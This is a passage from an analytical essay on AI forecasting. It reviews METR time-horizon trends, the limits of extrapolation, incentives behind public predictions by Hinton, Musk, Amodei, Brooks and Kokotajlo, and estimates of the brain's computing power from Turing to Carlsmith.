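Forecasters can avoid having to convert loss into ability by measuring ability directly and extending the trend. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) did this for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person between a few seconds and many hours. They ran AI models on these tasks and fitted a curve to each model's success rate against the time each task takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which its curve crosses 50%. If a model succeeds on 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 10% of six-hour tasks, its horizon is one hour.

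The time horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and 2025. Kwa and colleagues warned that growth might have sped up in 2024. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (January 2026) revised its tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

The table shows what each rate would imply two years after a model reaches 16 hours, using 40-hour weeks and 2,000-hour years.

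| Period used | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 207 days | 12 times | 184 hours (4.6 working weeks) |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48 times | 760 hours (19 working weeks) |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 295 times | 4,700 hours (2.4 working years) |

The longest forecast is about 26 times the shortest, although all three are based on the same kind of measurement and assume steady growth. The difference comes mostly from how much past data each one includes.

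The year after the first study is a short test of the original trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Doubling every 207 days would have raised this to a little over three hours by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). That is almost four times what the original trend predicted. Doubling every 89 days would have given about 15 hours, much closer to the actual figure, but METR had calculated that rate using models released over most of the same year.

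Later estimates fall between the two. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gave 4 to 4.5 months, and Anthropic gave roughly four. These estimates probably share much of METR's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Doubling every four months would multiply the horizon by 64 in two years, from 16 hours to about half a working year.

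Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their assumptions about long timelines if AI can complete multi-week software projects on its own. The 50% horizon would reach several weeks within two years at any of the three rates in the table. But a model with that horizon would still fail about half the tasks of that length, and METR's tasks are tidier than most real projects.

METR can no longer measure the best models well. It estimated that Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model's horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so estimating it requires plenty of tasks that the model fails. METR has few tasks that are long enough, so one extra success on a very long task can change the estimate a lot. Adding longer tasks is difficult because a skilled person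 may have to spend days or weeks on each one to establish how long it takes.

METR's modelling choices also affect forecasts. A correction in March 2026 lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. With a doubling time of 89 days, that is about a month of progress, so it has little effect on a two-year forecast. Using a doubling time of 207 days instead of 89 changes the forecast far more.

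### When extrapolation fails

Simple trend rules were hard to beat in the 2022 forecasting tournament, but they fail when something changes the trend. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, argued that such forecasts are unreliable because we don't know all the conditions a trend depends on. Even someone who has found several can't be sure the list is complete, so they can't say how long the trend will last.

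The rate of progress can change, as it seems to have done for time horizons in 2024. Forecasters who use only recent data will notice a change sooner than those who use a longer period, but they are more likely to mistake a few unusually good models for a new trend. There is no general rule for how far back to go, so it is sensible to give forecasts based on several periods of past data.

Test scores also can't keep rising once they reach the maximum. If the best score rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, a straight line predicts 110% next. Forecasters can use a curve that flattens near 100%, but faulty questions may make the true maximum lower. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often reach their limits within two years of release. Forecasters then need a harder test, and they can't use the old trend to predict the first score on it.

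New methods can change even a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on making their models larger. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. The paper's model, Chinchilla, had a quarter as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) as the earlier model Gopher and trained on about four times as much data. It used about the same compute and did better on most tests. The earlier law described results under one way of training, so a forecaster who relied on it would have underestimated what the same compute could achieve.

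A new method doesn't always break a trend. Moore's law has held through several changes in chip technology because similar inventions had already contributed to the trend. The same may be true of time horizons, which kept rising as developers changed how they trained their models. Extrapolation is safest when new discoveries are likely to be about as large and as frequent as earlier ones. Sarma and colleagues recommend watching for sudden breaks as well as extending trends, since forecasters may not be able to tell in advance whether a discovery will break a trend.

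## Incentives and selection in public predictions

Forecasts may also be wrong because people predict whatever benefits them, a more cynical explanation than the honest mistakes discussed so far. A founder who says human-level AI is three years away may find it easier to raise money and get into the news, while a professor who says it is forty years away may sound more sensible. These incentives would produce some predictions that are too early and others that are too late, and the record contains both.

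Two other things could have the same effect. People who expect fast progress may be more likely to go into AI, in which case their early dates are sincere. Journalists may also repeat the boldest statements and leave out the qualifications, so the public hears more extreme predictions than experts make.

A single prediction is rarely enough to tell whether incentives, sincere enthusiasm or journalists shaped it, but each explanation implies a different pattern. If forecasters are responding to incentives, their forecasts should change when the incentives change. If they are sincere enthusiasts, they should give early dates even in an anonymous survey. If journalists are responsible, the original statement should be more cautious than the version people remember.

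### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Google, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious that within five years deep learning is going to do better" than radiologists, and added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already" (The New Republic, 2024).

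The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton was an expert on whether AI could read scans, but whether to stop training radiologists also depended on their other work and on how regulators and insurers would behave, subjects he knew much less about.

The advice was wrong. The number of radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Hospitals can't find enough of them, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Diagnosis takes only about a third of their time, and the main public health insurance programmes pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading.

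Hinton's prediction itself came closer to being right. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested general-purpose AI models on 50 difficult cases. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and the best model 30%, so AI had not caught up by the five-year deadline. A second version used 200 cases and newer models. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the most accurate model almost matched the radiologists. When the scoring also penalised confident mistakes, the radiologists earned 989 of 2,000 points and the best model 758. On this evidence, the ten-year version of Hinton's prediction looks likely to fail narrowly.

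Specialised tools might do better on routine scans. El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* (2026) argues that Hinton was right about reading images, because AI now equals or beats doctors on some of them. But its example, an analysis of 43 trials in which AI helped doctors find more polyps during colonoscopies, doesn't show that AI reads scans better than a radiologist does.

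Google stood to gain from excitement about deep learning, so incentives could explain Hinton's confidence. But he left the company in 2023 and still predicted that year that AI would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years. In May 2025 he conceded that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He seems to have believed what he said. His later statements don't rule out incentives, though, because he left Google to warn about the dangers of AI, and those warnings also get more attention if progress is fast.

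There is better evidence that writers distort predictions when they repeat them. The table adds two retellings to those already mentioned: Jones's (2026) commentary in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, and an entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions.

| Retelling | Deadline | What AI was supposed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | "Soon" | Read images better than doctors |
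| Quiroz-Gutierrez | Five years, "or 10 at most" | Do radiologists' tasks better and end the profession |
| AuntMinnie | Five years | Everything radiologists can do |
| El Espectador | Five years | Replace radiologists |
| Boys Who Cried AI | 2021 | Do better than radiologists, which it treats as a forecast about jobs |

Only one of the five accounts mentions ten years, and it changes Hinton's "might be" to "at most". Most of them also turn his claim about reading scans into one about the whole profession. Hinton encouraged this reading by telling people to stop training radiologists, but the prediction people remember is bolder than the one he made. It may also have done some harm, since the New Republic's writer, a trainee radiologist, knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

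### Driverless cars and computer code

Executives who predicted driverless cars had clearer financial reasons for optimism. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) tracks 20 such predictions that Brooks collected in 2017. Eighteen have come due, some of them seven years ago. Brooks, a roboticist who has worked on AI since 1976, says that none of the 18 has come true, either on time or late.

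Elon Musk's predictions for Tesla fit the incentive explanation best. In April 2019 he said that "next year for sure" there would be "over a million robotaxis on the road". Tesla's Austin service began in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front seat. That October Musk promised 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, but in November he promised only to double the fleet. He also wanted to expand to six other cities by year-end, and Tesla reached none of them. Many customers had paid in advance for software that was supposed to let their own cars work as taxis, so Tesla earned money from the prediction long before it proved wrong.

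Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, also needed investors and raised $5.6 billion to expand. It promised to add service in Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did so. This prediction was easier because it covered one year of the company's own plans, but it shows that a company with money at stake can make accurate forecasts.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months", and that it might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He didn't make clear whose code he meant. Anthropic later reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, eight months after the first deadline. Anthropic is probably one of the heaviest users of its own tools, so the share across all software must be lower, and the prediction failed.

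Amodei's forecast was still far more accurate than a forecast of no change. Claude's share of Anthropic's code had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so a forecast that it would stay there would have been off by about 80 percentage points. Anthropic sells coding tools, which gave Amodei a reason to exaggerate, but he also knew more than most people about what the next models could do. Someone who wanted attention without accountability would have chosen a longer deadline than six months.

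In May 2025 Amodei gave his best-known warning, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Nobody can check the prediction until 2030, and even then the word "could" will make it hard to mark wrong.

### Sceptics under the same rule

Sceptics have interests too. Brooks's company Robust.AI makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he is a prominent critic of humanoid ones. But his predictions are easier to check than most forecasters', because on 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about cars, AI and space travel and promised to review them every year until 2050. Brooks (2022) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that he was reacting to hype that had led the press and public to expect truck-driving jobs to disappear soon.

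In 2026 he concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well, though he had been a little too optimistic overall. The table lists some of his predictions.

| Prediction in 2018 | Date | Situation by January 2026 | Brooks's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere within its area | Not before 2032 | Waymo had run a similar service in San Francisco since 2024 | Doesn't really count, because people help remotely |
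| Electric cars make up 30% of US sales | Not before 2027 | 10.5% in the best quarter | Far too optimistic |
| The "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models became famous in 2023 | Correct |
| A chatbot that keeps long-term context and isn't repetitive | Demonstration from 2023, in use by 2025 | Chatbots were fluent, but he thought their memory inadequate | Too optimistic |
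| A robot demonstrates delivering a parcel from the street to inside a house | Not before 2025 | No demonstration | Too optimistic |

Brooks sometimes judges his own predictions too harshly. A prediction that something won't happen before 2027 is wrong only if it happens earlier, so slow sales of electric cars don't refute it. This makes "not before" a safe way to phrase a sceptical forecast, because no delay can count against it.

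Brooks is more generous in counting large language models as the next big thing *beyond* deep learning, which is odd because they are a form of it, and he himself describes them as the same kind of network with many more layers. The taxi prediction is a more serious problem. In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, an online discussion started by calvinfo, a reader accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo's cars drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024. Brooks writes that cars like Waymo's are believed to call on remote staff every few miles. Both could be right, because a request for advice doesn't end automated driving as a disengagement does.

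Remote help matters. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars asked staff for confirmation at dark traffic lights faster than the staff could answer, and stationary cars blocked junctions. But Brooks's 2018 prediction didn't mention remote staff. If Hinton's prediction is judged by its wording, Brooks's should be too, and it was about eight years too pessimistic. Brooks has spent his career in robotics, yet he still got the timing wrong, in the opposite direction from the executives, who predicted progress too early.

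Brooks's vaguer warnings are harder to score. In January 2024, he wrote that another AI winter may be "just around the corner" (Los Angeles Times, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, 2024). AI companies' revenue grew rapidly the following year, but because he wrote "may" and gave no date, he can say that the winter is still coming.

The same is true of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who published an article called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. ChatGPT came out eight months later, and scores on most benchmarks have risen a great deal since. As a forecast of what AI would soon be able to do, the title was badly wrong, but it included no deadline or measure of progress.

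Marcus has done better when he has been specific. In January 2025 he predicted that nobody would build AGI that year and that profits from AI models would remain modest or non-existent. Both predictions seem right. Revenue rose much faster than most people expected, but OpenAI and Anthropic still lost money. Another specific forecast, from 2022, is still open. He offered Musk a $100,000 bet that by the end of 2029 AI would not manage three of five tasks, which included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code.

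### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story describing each year from 2022 to 2026. More than a year before ChatGPT came out, he expected chatbots to become popular amid enormous hype. He was too cautious about the board game Diplomacy. He expected AI to match human experts in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was already among the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to help split the internet into ideological camps, and there is much less evidence of that.

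The scenario is impressive, but it gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. Admirers can cite its predictions about chatbots, while critics can cite those about propaganda. There is also a selection effect, because few people would still be reading a 2021 scenario by an unknown writer if it had turned out badly.

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI fully automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. Early in 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025. For each measurable prediction, they estimated how fast real progress was compared with the scenario. Progress that took eight months in the scenario but a year in reality had a pace of about 65%.

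Overall progress was also at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of the scenario was taking about 18 months. If that continued, the period the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Its members' timelines had lengthened during 2025. By the time of the grading, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

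People who grade their own work can choose a method that flatters them, but this group seems to have chosen an unflattering one. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a pace of 75%, and taking their median, 84%. The group averaged by category instead because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which would otherwise have dominated the result.

The group judged most of the verbal predictions to be on pace, though these left more room for generous grading. The scenario predicted that programmers would give instructions to coding agents through the messaging service Slack. The group hadn't seen much of this but thought the spirit of the prediction was right, because people were letting agents work more independently. It also admitted that one easy prediction, that companies would write down principles for their models to follow, had already come true when the scenario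 was published. One reader objected that claims about whether a model shares its developers' goals can't be graded strictly, unlike benchmark scores and revenue.

An outside grader would help with these judgements. The group took more care with the 2025 forecasting survey it helped run. AI Futures Project explains that Lifland kept his own place on the leaderboard anonymous because he decided how questions resolved and chose the scoring method. But even a perfect grader could have scored only the scenario's first nine months, when its predictions differed least from what other people expected.

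The title was also easy to misunderstand. A member of the group has said that 2027 was roughly the most likely year, which can be much earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next eight years a 10% chance. The most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't reach 50% until 2030. A newspaper that reports "AI in 2027" then makes the forecast seem three years earlier than its median, even though it misquotes no one. Yudkowsky thought the title sacrificed credibility for short-term attention. Kokotajlo replied that it wasn't his first choice, and that the group would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had complained before publication.

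### Did funders prefer late dates?

Yudkowsky has also made the most detailed accusation that incentives favour *late* dates. In 2025 he argued that Open Philanthropy and parts of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers, had settled on views that sounded respectable. He said that before ChatGPT they expected AGI to be at least 30 years away and gave it less than a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that these beliefs determined who received funding.

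His main example was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors for Open Philanthropy, which had a median date of about 2050. He said staff had told him such views would determine whether MIRI, which he co-founded, got funding. He also pointed to a contest in which Open Philanthropy invited challenges to its views. He said all the prize money went to entries that argued for later dates or lower risk.

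People familiar with Open Philanthropy disputed this. One wrote that many staff had expected AGI within 30 years and put the risk above 10%, and that most of the money for AI safety had probably gone to work aimed at such scenarios. Others questioned whether Yudkowsky's forecasts had been any better. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, a date that could turn out to be less accurate than 2050. He answered that he had objected to Cotra's report because nobody knew the date.

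The strongest reply was that forecasters outside the funder, Open Philanthropy, were even more cautious. Cotra's report projected a $1 billion training run in 2025. Two years after the report, superforecasters expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Yudkowsky suggested the superforecasters might have sensed what kind of disagreement Open Philanthropy wanted to hear. But the theory is very hard to test if it can explain away independent forecasts this easily.

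Open Philanthropy published and promoted a median of 2050, so it helped to spread a late date. It is much less clear that it chose this date because it sounded respectable. Surveys of AI researchers at the time gave dates about ten years later, so a funder that wanted to sound respectable could have quoted those. To judge the contest, we would need to know how many entries argued for earlier dates and how good they were. Most of the other evidence comes from the recollections of people who have worked for Open Philanthropy or wanted its money.

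One recollection supports a different version of the accusation. A participant remembered a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy said they took early dates seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would attract people to AI who didn't appreciate the danger. If this account is right, public forecasts were later than private ones, but the motive was to avoid speeding up AI development.

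### How much incentives explain

Forecasters also make large errors when their incentives should favour accuracy. Hypermind's forecasters earned money for being right, yet they greatly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark. Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys gave late dates for tasks that AI was about to do, though they had little to gain from doing so. Fear of embarrassment might have made some of them cautious, but these errors look much more like mistakes about the technology.

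The journalist Dylan Matthews describes how people can be slow to change their views even without a financial incentive. In 2015 he criticised effective altruists for worrying about advanced AI. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026), he explains that he had assumed mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing if the danger were real. Relying on respectable opinion as evidence misled him. He now works for Open Philanthropy, since renamed, so he has an interest in praising the people he once criticised, but his account of his own mistake is believable.

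Self-selection better explains why AGI researchers expect human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers do, but it doesn't show which group is wrong. In AI Digest's 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI soon didn't have noticeably worse short-term judgement.

Incentives probably matter most when a company can profit from a promise before the deadline, as Tesla did. They may also affect how confidently people speak and how often they are invited to speak. Lists of failed predictions make failure look more common than it is because they leave out the predictions that came true. If an archive lists 50 failures, the failure rate is 83% if they came from 60 predictions, but 1% if they came from 5,000.

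Lists of failed predictions also include more optimists than sceptics, because critics can check "within five years" against a date but have no date for "hitting a wall". Lists of successes have the opposite fault. Matthews chose his examples after seeing how they turned out. He names several people he met or heard about in 2015 who went on to important careers in AI. He also praises Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of $520 billion in AI infrastructure investment in 2026; the total is heading for $650 billion to $700 billion. To his credit, he also mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose speculation often went badly wrong.

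Brooks's list is more informative than either kind because he fixed its contents in 2018, before he knew the results. But it contains only the predictions he decided to publish. He nearly included a date by which Bitcoin, then around $13,000, would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew too little about the subject.

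## Estimating the computing power needed from the human brain

Some forecasters have tried to calculate the date of human-level AI from the computing power of the human brain, instead of relying on judgement. Their interests can still influence the assumptions, but readers can see each assumption and change it. The argument goes like this:

1. The brain shows that some finite amount of computing is enough for human-level intelligence.
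2. A machine will need about the same amount.
3. The amount of computing that a given sum of money buys grows at a known rate.
4. Lack of computing power is what holds AI back.
5. So human-level AI will arrive at about the time that affordable computers match the brain.

The first premise is the easiest to accept, since it holds unless the brain does something no computer could imitate. But it doesn't establish how much computing power is needed, and the published estimates that AI Impacts (2015) collected range from about 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second.

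### Turing's estimate of memory

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing estimated the brain's memory rather than its speed. He reported guesses that the brain stores between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits (bits). He favoured the low end and thought that about 10⁹ bits would be enough for a machine to do well at his test. He also thought that existing machines were probably fast enough, which left programming as the main problem. In an earlier lecture, according to KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*, he had estimated the brain's memory at 10¹⁰ bits and that of the ACE, a computer he had designed, at about 200,000.

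Turing asked for a memory of 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. According to Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), supercomputers had a billion bytes by 1990, eight times as much. That was ten years before Turing's date of 2000, and no program was close to passing as a person. Turing was even further off on speed. The first electronic computers did a few thousand calculations per second, and later estimates for the brain are all at least a hundred million times higher.

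### Moravec's calculation from the retina

Hans Moravec began estimating the brain's speed when he was a student. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the early 1970s his computer was far too slow for even basic vision. His supervisor, John McCarthy, thought existing machines were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theory was missing. Moravec compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and estimated the brain's speed at about 10¹² operations per second. Computers in AI laboratories ran at about 10⁶, so other researchers found his estimate very pessimistic. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that speed in about ten years by linking a million cheap chips.

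For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he started instead from the retina, because engineers had already written programs that did part of its job. His 1998 version has four steps:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one reports edges or movement in a small patch of the image.
2. The retina handles about ten images per second, so it makes 10 million detections per second.
3. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions per second.
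4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. In *Mind Children* Moravec scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and this raised his estimate tenfold. *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998) includes an objection by Anders Sandberg, who preferred to count neurons and thought the brain had only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be too small, but a lower ratio would make it too large. Sandberg's separate estimate, based on signals between groups of neurons, was higher, at 10¹⁶.

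Moravec replied that evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones, so volume is the better guide. He admitted that the retina is not typical. It may do more computation per unit of volume than most brain tissue because vision matters so much, or less because it has to be thin and transparent.

Moravec also thought chess supported his figure. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second, and an ordinary chess program needs about 16,000 instructions per position. Deep Blue was therefore doing the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the retina calculation had given 10¹⁵ instructions per second, an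 efficiency of one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the chess comparison is hardly evidence for his figure.

Moravec's dates depend on the price of the machine. He recalls predicting in *Mind Children* that a $10,000 computer would reach 10¹³ operations per second by about 2020 or 2030, but Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that the book predicted human-level AI by 2010. The earlier date may refer to supercomputers, which he expected to reach that speed long before cheap machines did. In 1998 he predicted that home computers costing about $1,000 would reach 10¹⁴ before 2030. He expected intelligence to take longer, and in *Rise of the Robots* he gave 2050 as the date by which robots with that much computing power would start to rival people.

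### Counting connections and simulating cells

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from the number of connections between neurons. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this by about 2020. According to Dettmers (2015), he allowed another ten years for the software and expected human-level AI in 2030.

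Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, considered the more demanding project of copying a brain's workings in a computer. The computing power needed depends on how much biological detail the copy has to include. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists their estimates in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a computer does per second.

| What the computer simulates | FLOP/s | Supercomputer | $1 million computer |
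|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons sending signals to one another | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity in detail | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| The cells' chemistry as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

Participants in their workshop considered these three levels the most plausible. The highest figure is ten million times the lowest, and 100 billion times Moravec's. Much of the gap with Moravec's figure exists because he wanted a program that produced the same results as a piece of brain, while an emulation has to reproduce the process, including details that may make no difference to what the brain can do. Moravec acknowledged that his allowance of 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron was probably too small to simulate a real one.

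### Carlsmith's four methods

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) summarises the most thorough attempt so far to estimate the computing power needed. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy with a background in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods.

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
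|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between brain cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Moravec's figure for the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional | Neural networks that imitate the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional | Neural networks that recognise images | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | The brain's energy supply | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | How fast the brain moves information | 10¹⁴ or less, or 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

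Carlsmith trusts the mechanistic method most. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and he thinks each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals arrive at synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP to work out the effect of each signal, which gives his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He doubts that learning and other kinds of signalling would raise the total much. Most of this range is below Kurzweil's estimate because Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations per second at each connection.

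The functional method is Moravec's approach with more ways of scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. Carlsmith finds that the brain is between 1,000 and a million times the size of the retina, depending on whether he compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. He also points out that the retina does more than detect edges and movement; for example, it can anticipate motion and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use at least 10,000 times as much computing as Moravec estimated it needed, though they may use far more than the task requires.

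Carlsmith makes a similar estimate from image recognition. A network that classifies ten images per second, roughly the human rate, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. His middle estimate assumes that people use 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity for this task, and that fully matching them would take 100 times the network's computing power. The result is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls the numbers in both assumptions "very made-up".

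The limit method uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. A perfectly efficient computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP per second. The brain might compute in ways that erase few bits, so this isn't a strict ceiling. The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information, and Carlsmith hadn't checked those estimates closely.

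In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures. He also lists large gaps in neuroscience. For instance, nobody can record all the signals that a single neuron receives in a living brain.

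### Does a machine need as much as the brain?

Even an exact figure for the brain's computing power would not tell us the minimum a machine needs. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only example nearby contains 100,000 bricks. The example shows 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use far fewer. The brain had to fit into a skull, run on little energy and evolve from earlier designs, so engineers may find something more efficient. They may also find only much less efficient methods, in which case the brain's figure would be too low.

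Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks comparing AI's computing needs with the brain's is worthless for forecasting. In a 2021 essay that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We can see that computers use energy very differently from brains. He thinks they will use computation just as differently, and that comparing computation seems better than comparing energy only because we know less about it.

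This is a good objection to treating the brain's figure as a target. But the brain does run on 20 watts, so a good enough design could run on very little power. In the same way, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s may be enough for a good enough program. One reader of the debate suggested that the brain's figure could therefore be an upper limit on the computing power needed, if researchers always find the best method soon after they have the computing power to use it. That condition makes the second premise depend on the fourth.

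Counting FLOP also leaves out other things a computer needs, such as memory. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, couldn't store the strengths of all its synapses, which would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step.

### When computers reached the estimates

Computers have already matched many of these figures. The table shows some of the machines that did so and what AI could do at the time.

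| Estimate | Hardware that matched it | AI at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: 10⁹ bits | Supercomputers by 1990 | Expert systems did narrow jobs |
| Moravec, 1974: 10¹² | Supercomputers by 1998 | Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, and programs took dictation |
| Moravec, 1988: 10¹³ | Supercomputers by the early 2000s, and a $6 million cluster in 2004 | Engineers were building vehicles that steered by camera |
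| Moravec, 1998: 10¹⁴ | One $10,000 graphics chip by 2020 | GPT-3 wrote fluent text but was poor at mathematics |
| Carlsmith, 2020: 10¹⁵ | Ten of these chips ($100,000) | The same |
| Kurzweil, 1999: 2 × 10¹⁶ | 200 of these chips ($2 million) | The same |

Supercomputers passed 10¹³ operations per second more than twenty years ago without producing human-level AI, so matching the brain's speed alone is not enough. Moravec could answer that AI researchers weren't using those machines. The vehicles in the third row used computers that performed about 10⁹ operations per second, which he considered the brainpower of a guppy. In 1998 he argued that AI would have to wait for cheap computing, because nobody would devote a $20 million computer to imitating one person when millions of people were already available.

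That last argument was mistaken because a robot's learning, unlike an animal's, can be copied from one machine to another, as Moravec himself pointed out in his paper. A company that spends $20 million developing an artificial worker can then run as many copies as it has computers for. For this reason, AI companies have spent far more than that on single models.

These hardware forecasts have a mixed record. The graphics chip reached 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at ten times Moravec's target price. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the same speed will cost $1,000 in about 2028, as he predicted. Kurzweil's forecast was much less accurate. At the chip's price, $1,000 bought about 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2020, 2,000 times less than he had expected. Sandberg and Bostrom's supercomputer forecast for 2019 was close, since Japan's Fugaku reached about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020. These comparisons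 are rough, because Moravec's instructions per second aren't quite the same as FLOP/s, and chips rarely reach their top speed on real programs.

### How errors change the date

The method turns an estimate for the brain into a date with one division. Forecasters measure the gap between what a budget buys today and what the machine needs in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. They then divide by the growth in computing, in OOMs per year:

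years to wait = gap in OOMs ÷ growth in OOMs per year

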